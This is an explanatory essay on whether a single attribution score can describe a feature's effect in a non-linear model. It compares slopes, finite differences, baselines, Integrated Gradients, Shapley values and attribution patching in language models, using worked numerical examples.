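# Whether one attribution score can describe a feature's effect in a non-linear model

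## What a feature's effect is and how one number can describe it

Feature attribution techniques in machine learning describe how much each part of a model's input, or some quantity inside the model, matters to the model's output. A lender might want to know which entries on an application lowered a credit score, and a doctor might want to know which region of a scan led a classifier to its label. The techniques give each feature one number, called an attribution score. Researchers have proposed dozens of these techniques in the past decade, and they often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such problems to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

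A single number, the slope, fully describes a feature's effect when the model's output changes linearly with that feature and the slope doesn't depend on other features. Otherwise, there are several reasonable ways to summarize the effect as one number, and they give different values.

### The model as a function

A trained model is a mathematical function, so the same inputs give the same output. We write the output as f(x, z), where x is the feature whose effect we want to describe and z is all the other inputs. Many models have more than one output, and the analyst has to pick one, such as the score for a particular label or the log-probability of a particular word.

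Whether a feature's effect is constant can depend on which output we measure. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A feature has a constant effect on the sum, but its effect on the probability varies from one input to the next, as Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) point out in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*.

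In the simplest case, the feature is an input. Scholbeck and colleagues take a district in the Boston housing data that averages 6.54 rooms per dwelling and change that value to 7.54, leaving the crime rate, tax rate and other inputs unchanged. The effect of one extra room for that district is the difference between the model's two price predictions.

A feature can also be a quantity inside the model. A neural network computes in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. Researchers often look for meaningful quantities in an activation by training a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activation as a weighted sum of a few features from the thousands it has learned. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write the activation as H and the output as F(H). An intervention adds an edit Δ to the activation,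 and its effect is F(H + Δ) − F(H). Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation. Ablation sets the feature to zero or to a reference mean, and patching sets it to its value on another prompt.

One of their examples uses Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting one internal feature to zero raised the probability to 0.403. Setting another to zero barely changed it, although that edit was four times as large and a ranking based on observed activations had put that feature first. Guo and colleagues chose the example after their main analyses, as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens. It does show that a feature can be large, or correlated with the output, and still have little effect on it. For this reason, "effect" here means how the output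 changes when the feature changes.

Holding everything else fixed means something slightly different for inputs and internal features. For an input, it means keeping the other inputs at their values. For an internal feature, it means keeping the prompt and the rest of the activation at that layer unchanged, while the model recomputes all later layers from the edited activation.

In both settings the edited case may be one that never occurs. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots* (2025) gives the example of a bike-rental model, where raising the temperature to 30 degrees Celsius while keeping the season at winter produces a day nobody has seen. The effect is also a property of the model and need not hold in the world. Even if the model predicts more rentals on such a day, people might not actually rent more bikes.

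### Slope, difference, curve and baseline

The slope is the rate at which the output changes as x begins to move:

∂f/∂x = the limit of [f(x + h, z) − f(x, z)] / h as h shrinks to 0

A feature's slope describes the model at one input and may differ at the next. For a neural network, it takes little computation, since one backward pass (the same calculation that training uses) gives the slopes for all features.

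A finite difference is the change in output for a step of stated size h:

f(x + h, z) − f(x, z)

No approximation enters here. The price is that a finite difference contains nothing about what happened between the two ends of the step.

Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes:

∂²f/∂x²

By Taylor's theorem, the finite difference of a smooth function over a step of size h equals h times the slope plus ½h² times the curvature at some point along the step. Predicting the change from the slope alone therefore gives an error proportional to that curvature and to the square of the step. Scholbeck and colleagues draw a function for which extending the slope at x = 0.5 to x = 1.5 gives an error almost as large as the true change.

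Many neural networks use the ReLU, a function that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and its slope changes only at the kinks. The curvature can therefore be zero at the input even if the slope changes within the next unit.

The response curve is the output as x runs over a range of values t while z stays put:

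r(t) = f(t, z)

To draw the curve for one input, the analyst replaces x with each value on a grid and records the model's output each time. Statisticians call it a ceteris paribus curve or an individual conditional expectation curve, the name used in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013). The slope is the steepness of this curve at the actual value of x, and a finite difference is the vertical distance between two of its points. Molnar plots how four bike-rental models' predictions for the same day change with temperature. The linear model gives a straight line and the decision tree a single jump. A random forest (an average of many trees) and a support vector machine both give curves that rise and then flatten, though the support vector machine's curve dips slightly at very high temperatures.

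A baseline is a reference input (x′, z′) that stands for the feature being absent. It defines an output gap:

f(x, z) − f(x′, z′)

A contribution score is a feature's share of this gap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For object recognition networks, it proposes an entirely black image as the baseline.

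The choice of baseline matters even in tiny models. Sarpong and Commey take the product f(x, z) = xz at x = z = 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), the output rises by 1, and each feature gets ½ because the two play identical parts. From (1, 0), the output also rises by 1, but z gets all of it because only z has changed. Both attributions are valid because they answer different comparisons.

Saturation is what happens when the response has levelled off after already moving the output:

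∂f/∂x ≈ 0 at x, although f(x, z) − f(x′, z) ≠ 0

A score based on the slope at the input can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is the same function as min(x, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 2. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the score gives the network's only feature no credit.

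Interaction means that the effect of x depends on the value of z. For a smooth function this shows up as a non-zero mixed derivative:

∂²f/∂x∂z ≠ 0

In language models, a feature's effect often depends on context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual active features, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores for the next word changed. Few features shifted those scores in a consistent direction.

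### Why a linear model raises no difficulty

Suppose the model is f(x, z) = b + wx + vz, with b, w and v constants. The slope in x is w at every input. A step of h in x changes the output by wh, wherever it starts and whatever z is. The response curve is a straight line with slope w, the contribution of x relative to a baseline x′ is w(x − x′), and all second derivatives are zero. All these descriptions of x's effect follow from w.

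This is agreement in content, and the numbers can still look very different. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a linear model that predicts the capital two investments will produce in ten years as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, they contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final $115,000, and the first now ranks higher. The rankings differ because the slopes show where to put new money, while the contributions show where the final capital came from. Linearity guarantees only that one can convert between them.

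Ancona and colleagues also prove a converse of sorts for four gradient-based methods and a fifth that sets one feature at a time to zero. They consider a demanding property, that the scores for any group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. The five methods all have this property only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case they give identical scores. The fifth method alone can have it for a non-linear model. Curvature and interaction between features are different reasons a single number can fail, and a model that adds up a separate curved function of each feature has no interaction, so removing one feature would not alter the effect of removing another.

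*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) bounds how far the agreement can fail. The bound applies to any method whose scores add up to the output gap, are zero for a feature the model ignores, and add when two models are added together. If the scores also respond smoothly to changes in the model, and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, then each score equals slope times distance from the baseline plus a remainder of at most LdM/2. Here L is a constant for the method and input, d is the number of features, and M is the largest size of the model's matrix of second derivatives. A linear model has M = 0, so the remainder vanishes. An image with thousands of pixels has a large d, so the bound allows a large remainder unless the model is very nearly linear.

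### An example that bends, reverses and interacts

A function with two features is enough to separate the descriptions:

f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz

The first term is the saturating network above, and the second is the product that made the choice of baseline matter. Each row of the table gives the response curve in x for one value of z.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
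| z = −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| z = −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The slope in x is 1 + z below x = 1 and z above it, and it is undefined at x = 1. When z = 1, the first unit of x adds 2 to the output and the next adds only 1. When z = −0.5, the output rises by 0.5 over the first unit and falls by 0.5 over the next. When z = −1, the output stays constant over the first unit and then falls.

The first term bends the curve in the same way whatever z is. The second is linear in x for any given z, with a slope that changes with z. At z = 0 only the first term remains, and the curve is flat after x = 1.

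The direction of a feature's effect can reverse as its value changes. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) note in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that this often happens with health risks, since being underweight and being overweight can both be warning signs. Their example is a classifier that flags values far from zero. Its output falls from about 0.56 to 0.5 as the feature goes from −0.5 to 0, then rises to about 0.73 at 1, so no score with a fixed sign is right for both parts of this range.

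### Four questions behind one score

In their textbook chapter *Introduction to Instance-level Exploration*, Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski use a patient at risk of a heart attack to separate some of the questions a reader may want an explanation to answer. One is how much age, sex and smoking each contributed to the patient's risk score. Another is what the predicted risk would be if the patient smoked half as many cigarettes. They treat the model's local behaviour around the patient, including its curvature, as a further subject with its own methods. Separating a single stated change from a range of changes makes four questions, and their answers differ for the example function even at a single input, such as x = 2 and z = −0.5, where the output is 0.

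- What does a tiny change in x do? The slope is −0.5, so raising x by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.005.
- What does a stated change do? Lowering x from 2 to 1 raises the output by 0.5. Lowering it all the way to 0 changes nothing.
- How did the output come to differ from a reference? Relative to x = 0 with the same z, it does not differ. The gap is 0, and so is the contribution of x.
- How does the output behave over a range? It climbs to 0.5 at x = 1 and comes back down to 0 at x = 2.

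So −0.5, 0.5 and 0 are all correct scores for the same feature at the same input. A reader who takes the 0 to mean that x is irrelevant will be wrong, because nearly every change to x changes the output.

The main views on what to report start from different items on this list. Potyka and colleagues defend the slope, because for smooth models it is the only score that matches the model's behaviour under small enough changes. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer a contribution score measured from a baseline, because a slope can be zero for a feature that produced the whole output. The best-known scores of this kind are their own Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value from game theory. Scholbeck and colleagues would replace slopes with finite differences and report with each one a measure of how well a straight line fits the response along the step. Goldstein and colleagues plot the whole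 response curve for each input, because averaging the curves can hide how much they differ. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, add terms for pairs of features, because the separate effects of several features may not sum to their combined effect when they change together.

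## The case for reporting the slope

The slope measures exactly how a tiny change in a feature would affect the output. It depends only on the model and the input, so the analyst doesn't have to decide what an absent feature looks like or how far to change the feature's value. Two networks that compute the same function also have the same slopes, even if their layers are arranged differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and think every attribution method should have it.

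The slope is also fast to compute, since one backward pass covers every feature, and the difference in speed is clear even on small models. Potyka and colleagues timed several methods on a laptop, using networks with five hidden layers of eight neurons each. Slopes took about 0.3 milliseconds. LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions at random points around the input, took 10 to 33 milliseconds, and a sampling approximation to Shapley values took between 178 milliseconds and 3.2 seconds. Potyka and colleagues estimated the slopes by nudging the inputs, and a backward pass would be faster still.

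A common complaint about slopes is that they are noisy. Sarpong and Commey note that in deep networks they can vary from one input to the next almost like white noise. Potyka and colleagues answer that a faithful score should be erratic where the model is erratic. They say many of the reported cases arise from discrete data such as words, where even the nearest neighbour is a sizeable step away. This is a fair defence of the slope as a description of the model, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants to act on the score, because its sign may flip after a very small change in the input.

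### How far a slope can be trusted

Using the slope f′(x) to predict a larger change means assuming that it stays the same along the way. If the curvature is never larger than K in size between x and x + h, the slope at x + s differs from f′(x) by at most K|s|. Adding up these differences along the step bounds the error of the first-order Taylor estimate, h·f′(x):

|f(x + h) − f(x) − h·f′(x)| ≤ ½Kh²

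Whether the estimate is good enough depends on both the step size and the curvature. It can be good enough for a strongly curved response if the step is short, or for a long step if the response is nearly straight. The error relative to the size of the estimate is at most K|h| / (2|f′(x)|), so the same curvature and step size can produce a larger relative error when the slope is small.

Sarpong and Commey's function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises quickly from 0 and levels off just below 1. Its slope at x = 1 is 0.034. The table compares the change in f predicted from that slope with the actual change as x decreases.

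| Decrease in x | Fall predicted by the slope | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00034 | 0.00035 |
| 0.1 | 0.0034 | 0.0044 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.993 |

The prediction is within 3% of the true value for the smallest step, but for the largest step the output falls about 29 times as far as predicted.

The same argument works when several features change together, or when the feature is a whole list of numbers inside a network. Let u be the list of values, δ the list of changes, g the slopes and H the matrix of second derivatives:

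f(u + δ) − f(u) = g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, bound the remainder by L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast the second derivatives change along the step. The off-diagonal entries of H are the mixed derivatives, so when several features change together, the error includes their interactions as well as the curvature of each feature's own response.

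### Gradient times input

People who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, to see how much the feature added to a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the slope as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. The resulting score is called gradient times input:

x · ∂f/∂x

Multiplying the slope by the input gives x · ∂f/∂x, the first-order Taylor estimate of how far the output would fall if x went to zero. This score therefore has a baseline of zero, while the slope alone has no baseline. For any other baseline x′, the score is (x − x′) · ∂f/∂x.

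Taimeskhanov and Garreau show why gradient times input is special among contribution scores. Their bound, described earlier, assumes three properties they call completeness, sensitivity and linearity. These properties determine the scores for simple models.

If a model uses only one feature, sensitivity gives every other feature a score of zero, so completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline. A linear model is a sum of one-feature models, so linearity fixes its scores too, and each feature gets its slope times its distance from the baseline. A smooth non-linear model equals its tangent plane at the input plus a remainder, so by linearity its scores are gradient times input (measured from the baseline) plus the scores the method gives the remainder.

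The smaller the remainder, the more reassuring this is. Their bound on it, LdM/2, includes the factor d because two inputs with d features between 0 and 1 can be up to √d apart. For 1 − e^(−5x) with a baseline of 0, d is 1, the largest second derivative M is 25 and the constant L is 2, so the bound is 25. The function stays between 0 and 1, and the actual discrepancy at x = 1 is 0.96.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the properties are too restrictive, and they don't offer the result as a defence of the slope. They warn that known faults of gradient times input, such as its tendency to act as an edge detector on images, may carry over to every method with these properties.

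### Saturation and flat predictions

The best-known objection to the slope is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose slope is 0 at x = 2. Multiplying the slope by the input still gives 0. The slope therefore fails their requirement that a feature get a non-zero score when the input and baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. In their experience with image classifiers, this failure leads slope-based scores to concentrate on irrelevant features. The smooth function 1 − e^(−5x) has a milder form of the problem at x = 1, where its slope is small but not zero.

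Classifiers normally saturate when they are confident. When a logistic function produces the probability p, its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the features that made the model confident end up with small slopes. Measuring the output before the logistic function removes this source of saturation, but units in earlier layers can still be saturated.

Tree models are an extreme case. A decision tree gives the same prediction everywhere between two splits, and random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine many such trees. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that most observations lie on flat pieces of these models, where the slope is zero. Every feature then gets a score of zero, even those the model relies on most. Potyka and colleagues defend the slope only for differentiable models with continuous features, so trees don't refute their argument.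 For other models, they regard LIME as the natural extension of the slope.

Defenders of the slope reply that zero correctly describes the effect of a small change. At x = 2, moving x slightly in either direction leaves the ReLU network's output unchanged, and someone considering a small adjustment should know that. Potyka and colleagues discuss the related case of a turning point, where a feature's effect changes sign. They grant that a slope of zero there may mislead, because the feature can matter nearby, but note that a smooth model also has small slopes close to that point. They think averaging slopes over a longer path can also mislead, because a single positive or negative average suggests that the output moves in one direction throughout.

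This reply is correct about small changes, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the output is high. No fixed distance counts as "close" either. At x = 1.01 the ReLU network has slope 0, but if x decreases by just over 0.01, the slope becomes 1. A smooth model's slope can't jump like this, but it can change almost as abruptly.

The slope can be exact for some changes in x and wrong for others, as the function f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz shows. At x = 2 and z = 1, the output is 3 and the slope in x is 1. That slope is exact for any step that stays above x = 1, so raising x to 10 adds exactly 8. If x is set to 0, the slope predicts a fall of 2, but the output falls by 3. The slope misses the 1 that min(x, 1) adds as x goes from 0 to 1. The error is the same for other values of z. At z = −0.5 the slope predicts a rise of 1 and the output doesn't change, and at z = −1 it predicts a rise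 of 2 and the output rises by 1. The slope accounts correctly for z in all these cases because z is held fixed. Since the curvature at x = 2 is zero, no derivative taken there would reveal the error.

The gradient times input scores also don't add up to the change in output here. At x = 2 and z = 1, each feature gets a score of 2, for a total of 4, but the output is only 3 higher than at (0, 0). The total includes the product xz twice and omits the saturated term.

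### Patching in language models

The slope takes little compute to calculate, which matters most inside language models, where the features are internal activations and there may be billions of them. The standard way to measure an activation's effect is activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates it with a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right continuation is "John". The output of interest is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

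1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but replace one activation with its saved value and let the later layers recompute.
3. Record how much the output changed, then repeat for the next activation.

If replacing one activation switches the model's preference to "Mary", that activation carries information about who gave the bag. The change in preference is an exact finite difference, but measuring each one takes a separate run of the model.

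Attribution patching estimates all of these differences together. It needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the corrupted one. The estimate for an activation a is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · (slope of the output with respect to a, on the corrupted prompt)

Attribution patching uses the same Taylor estimate, with the step determined by the clean prompt. Nanda calculates how much faster it is for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1,200 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster. Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a sensible analyst would patch large groups first and split up only the important ones. But exhaustive patching soon becomes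 impractical at finer scales. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the model Chinchilla 70B.

The estimates are also easy to combine because they add up, which exact effects don't generally do. A head's estimate is the sum of its estimates at each position, and an attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates.

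Researchers use these estimates to look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy estimated the importance of every connection between components and removed the least important ones. Their method outperformed the other circuit-finding methods of the time. Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching as a standard tool for this work, which now extends to sparse autoencoder features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI apply attribution to such features to investigate unwanted behaviour.

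Patches are often large steps, so the Taylor bound matters in practice. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, where a patch replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position. Syed and colleagues gradually moved one connection towards its value on the corrupted prompt and found that the response flattened, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also warns that errors can be large because the estimate misses the curvature of a patch. The effects of small interventions are easier to estimate. In one set of very small steering edits, Guo and colleagues found that the slope had the right sign in all 380 comparisons.

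The slope occasionally shows an effect that an exact patch misses. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when certain other heads stop working, so replacing one of those other heads may have little overall effect. Nanda found that the slope could still identify the head as important, because the backups' compensation is strongly non-linear and doesn't cancel the head's effect at the start of the step. This is useful for finding redundant parts, although the estimate may have the wrong sign.

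Nanda recommends the slope as a filter, as do Kramár and colleagues. The analyst ranks all components by their estimates and patches them one at a time, starting from the top. If an unimportant component ranks too high, the analyst does one extra run. Ranking an important one too low is worse, because the analyst may never get to it.

Saturation produces errors of this second kind. An attention head compares a query from one position with keys from others and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. When a weight is already close to 0 or 1, its slope with respect to the query or key is nearly zero, even if patching the query or key would change the weight a lot. In the model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys that had large effects but ranked low, and patching these often changed the attention weights substantially.

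## The case for a contribution score measured from a baseline

A contribution score explains a prediction by comparing it with another one. If a model gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.8 and a reference applicant a risk of 0.2, advocates of these scores want to divide the extra 0.6 among the features, with nothing left over. Sundararajan and colleagues think such a full breakdown is clearly desirable when people use the output as an amount and not only to pick a label, as with a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. A customer who pays $300 more than the reference customer can fairly ask where the $300 came from. Slopes can't provide that breakdown because they don't generally add up to the difference.

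This kind of accounting has also helped researchers find a fault in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to networks that predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. In one network, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of a molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%. In another, several atoms had identical scores although they had different neighbours, because a design flaw made the network treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond.

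### Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

Let u be the list of feature values for the input and u′ the list for the baseline. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from u′ to u and averages the slopes it meets on the way. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂uᵢ (u′ + α(u − u′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line already covered. The integral is the average slope in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. Gradient times input, measured from the same baseline, uses the same distance but only the slope at the end of the line. In practice, a computer averages the slopes at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the exact integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so non-linear.

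The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. It starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i has its turn. The size of that change can depend on which features have already switched, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

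φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders of [v(Pᵢ and i) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here d is the number of features, Pᵢ is the set of features that come before i in the order, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. Since this calculation uses only outputs, it also works for tree models, whose slopes are zero almost everywhere.

An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ combinations of d features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP, a widely used method and software package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes methods that don't need to evaluate every combination. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for a sample of combinations. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly.

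### Completeness, sensitivity and linearity

Completeness means that the scores add up to f(u) − f(u′). For Integrated Gradients, this follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At any point on the line from u′ to u, the output's rate of change is a sum with one term per feature, the feature's slope times its difference from the baseline. Integrating the sum gives f(u) − f(u′), and integrating each term gives that feature's score. For the Shapley value, switching the features from baseline to actual values in any one order moves the output in steps from f(u′) to f(u), so the changes add up to f(u) − f(u′). The scores are averages of these changes over all orders, so they have the same total.

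Sensitivity, as before, means that a feature gets a non-zero score if it alone accounts for a difference in output, and a score of zero if the output does not depend on it. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. An analyst can therefore explain the average of several models by averaging their explanations.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the gap satisfies completeness and linearity, gives zero to a feature that never changes the output, and gives equal scores to interchangeable features. Sarpong and Commey sketch the argument, starting with a game that pays 1 if everyone in some group takes part and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group must get nothing, and the members are interchangeable, so they must share the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity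 determines its scores too. Lundberg and Lee gave a version of the theorem for machine learning. A thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), proves a uniqueness result of this kind and corrects parts of their proofs.

Integrated Gradients has its own uniqueness theorem. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores that add up to the change in the model's output, but among methods that use a single path, only Integrated Gradients, which follows the straight line, always gives interchangeable features equal scores. The theorem doesn't cover the Shapley value, which averages over many paths, each changing one feature at a time.

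The two methods can therefore disagree even though both have all of these properties. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x, z) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x is smaller than z, so Integrated Gradients gives x the whole increase of 1. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

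### Many measurements, one number

The function from the earlier sections, f(x, z) = min(x, 1) + xz, shows what happens to the information these methods collect. Its output is 0 at the baseline, (0, 0).

| Input | Output | Change from x if x switches first | Change from x if z switches first | Score for x | Score for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

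Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as the Shapley value for both inputs. At (2, 1), these scores explain the output of 3 sensibly and, unlike the gradient times input scores, have the right total. At (2, −0.5), x has a positive score, but raising x lowers the output.

The positive score is still correct as a contribution, because switching x from 0 to 2 raises the output by an average of 0.5 over the two orders. It doesn't imply that increasing x further would raise the output.

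The slopes that Integrated Gradients averages do include the reversal. Along the line from (0, 0) to (2, −0.5), the slope in x falls from 1 to 0.75 by the halfway point, drops to −0.25 as the first term saturates, and ends at −0.5. The average slope is 0.25, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the score of 0.5. A plot of the slopes would have shown the change of sign, though it wouldn't quite have been the response curve of x, because z also changes along the line.

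The Shapley calculation also loses information when it averages the changes of 1 and 0 to get 0.5, because only the separate changes show that the effect of x depends on z. But with a single baseline, it never evaluates the model at x = 1, where the output peaks, so the peak can't be recovered from its measurements. If the baseline is a whole dataset, the calculation evaluates the model at many values of x and then averages the results.

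Without interaction, it is easy to say which response curves share a score. If a model has one feature, or adds up a separate function of each feature, both methods give the difference between the two ends of that feature's curve. The shape in between has no influence. All four of these functions give x a score of 1 for an input of 2 and a baseline of 0:

| Response | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Slope at 2 |
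|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise, x/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rise, then level, min(x, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Level, then rise, max(x − 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overshoot, min(2x, 3 − x) | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Someone deciding whether to raise x above 2 would want to know which of these functions the model had learned. Completeness and linearity guarantee that the scores add up correctly, but impossibility theorems confirm that this is not enough to predict how the output will change.

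### What to compare with

The sign of a contribution can depend on the baseline. At (2, −0.5), the score for x is 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), 0 from (0, −0.5), and −0.5 from (1, −0.5). Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same score for all three baselines.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero and which contains no signal. The second condition matters because a slightly altered picture of a microscope can also score zero for "elephant", and if it were the baseline, the contribution scores would partly describe the microscope. For text, they suggest replacing each word's numerical representation with zeros. For object recognition, they use a black image. The distance uᵢ − u′ᵢ is then zero for every black pixel in the input, so Integrated Gradients must give those pixels a score of zero even if the model recognises the object by its dark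 parts.

Another option is to average over many baselines. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) describes Expected Gradients, which does this with examples drawn from the data. The scores then account for the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of one example but loses more detail. If the three baselines just mentioned had equal weight, x would get a score of 0.

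SHAP usually takes its baseline from a dataset too, and it then needs a rule for filling in the features that haven't switched yet. The interventional rule takes their values from the dataset regardless of the features already switched, while the conditional rule uses only values that are plausible given those features. The two rules give the same result if the features are independent, but otherwise they can differ a lot. If a model uses only income, and the data include a second column that always equals income, the interventional rule gives the second column no credit. The conditional rule gives it half, since knowing either column is enough to know the prediction. Sarpong and Commey describe a long dispute over this choice. Critics of the conditional rule object that it mixes up correlation with the model's use of a feature, and critics of the interventional rule object that it tests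 the model on combinations of values that never occur.

The points between the baseline and the input can be unrealistic as well, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several methods that replace the straight line with another route. One gradually sharpens a blurred image, and others stay close to images that are realistic under a generative model. On every route, the scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the two ends, but how that total is divided among the features can depend on the route. In the example at (2, 1), x gets a score of 1 if it is changed before z and 3 if it is changed after.

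Different baselines can be useful if the analyst picks them deliberately. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues with a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of a year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the scores explain why the network predicted 15.4°C and not 0°C, and highlight the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explain why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlight land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explain a difference of only 0.3°C, and all the scores are small.

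### Flat stretches of the path

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation at the input by averaging the gradient along the whole line from the baseline to the input. But Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that it can still fail in flat regions. Their example is ReLU(x + z − 2), with an input of (0, 0) and a baseline of (−1, −1). Because x + z − 2 is negative along the entire line, every slope is zero and both features score zero. Yet both features can affect the output. For example, raising x to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1.

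The example is correct, but its scores still add up as they should. The output is 0 at both ends of the line, so completeness requires the scores to add up to zero. In the smooth examples from Pramanik and colleagues, the slopes are tiny all along the line, so the output hardly changes and the scores must add up to almost zero. The argument does establish that a score of zero is no evidence that the model ignores a feature. Pramanik and colleagues propose adding second derivatives to the score, among other things, but in the ReLU example the second derivatives at the input are also zero.

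Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, address a different problem with flat stretches. In one of their image examples, the output for the correct label climbs from 0 to 7.2 in the first fifth of the line from a black image, and most of the line adds little. If the output is level, the slopes times the distances must add up to zero, but the terms for individual pixels can still be large and cancel out. Integrated Gradients includes these terms in the pixels' scores, where they look like noise. Walker and colleagues therefore multiply each slope by the rate at which the output is changing at that point:

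IDGᵢ = (uᵢ − u′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂uᵢ · (df/dα) dα

They tested the result on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. One test, the deletion test, removes pixels from the highest score down and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence falls, so a lower value is better. On ResNet-101, Integrated Gradients got 0.181 and the new method got 0.108. The new method beat Integrated Gradients and three other path methods in all twelve combinations of test and classifier.

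Walker and colleagues state that their scores keep completeness if the output never falls along the line, but the scores add up to the integral of (df/dα)², which usually differs from the change in output. For min(x, 1), with x going from 0 to 2, their score is 2 although the output rises by only 1. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the general rule that a weighted score is complete only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes.

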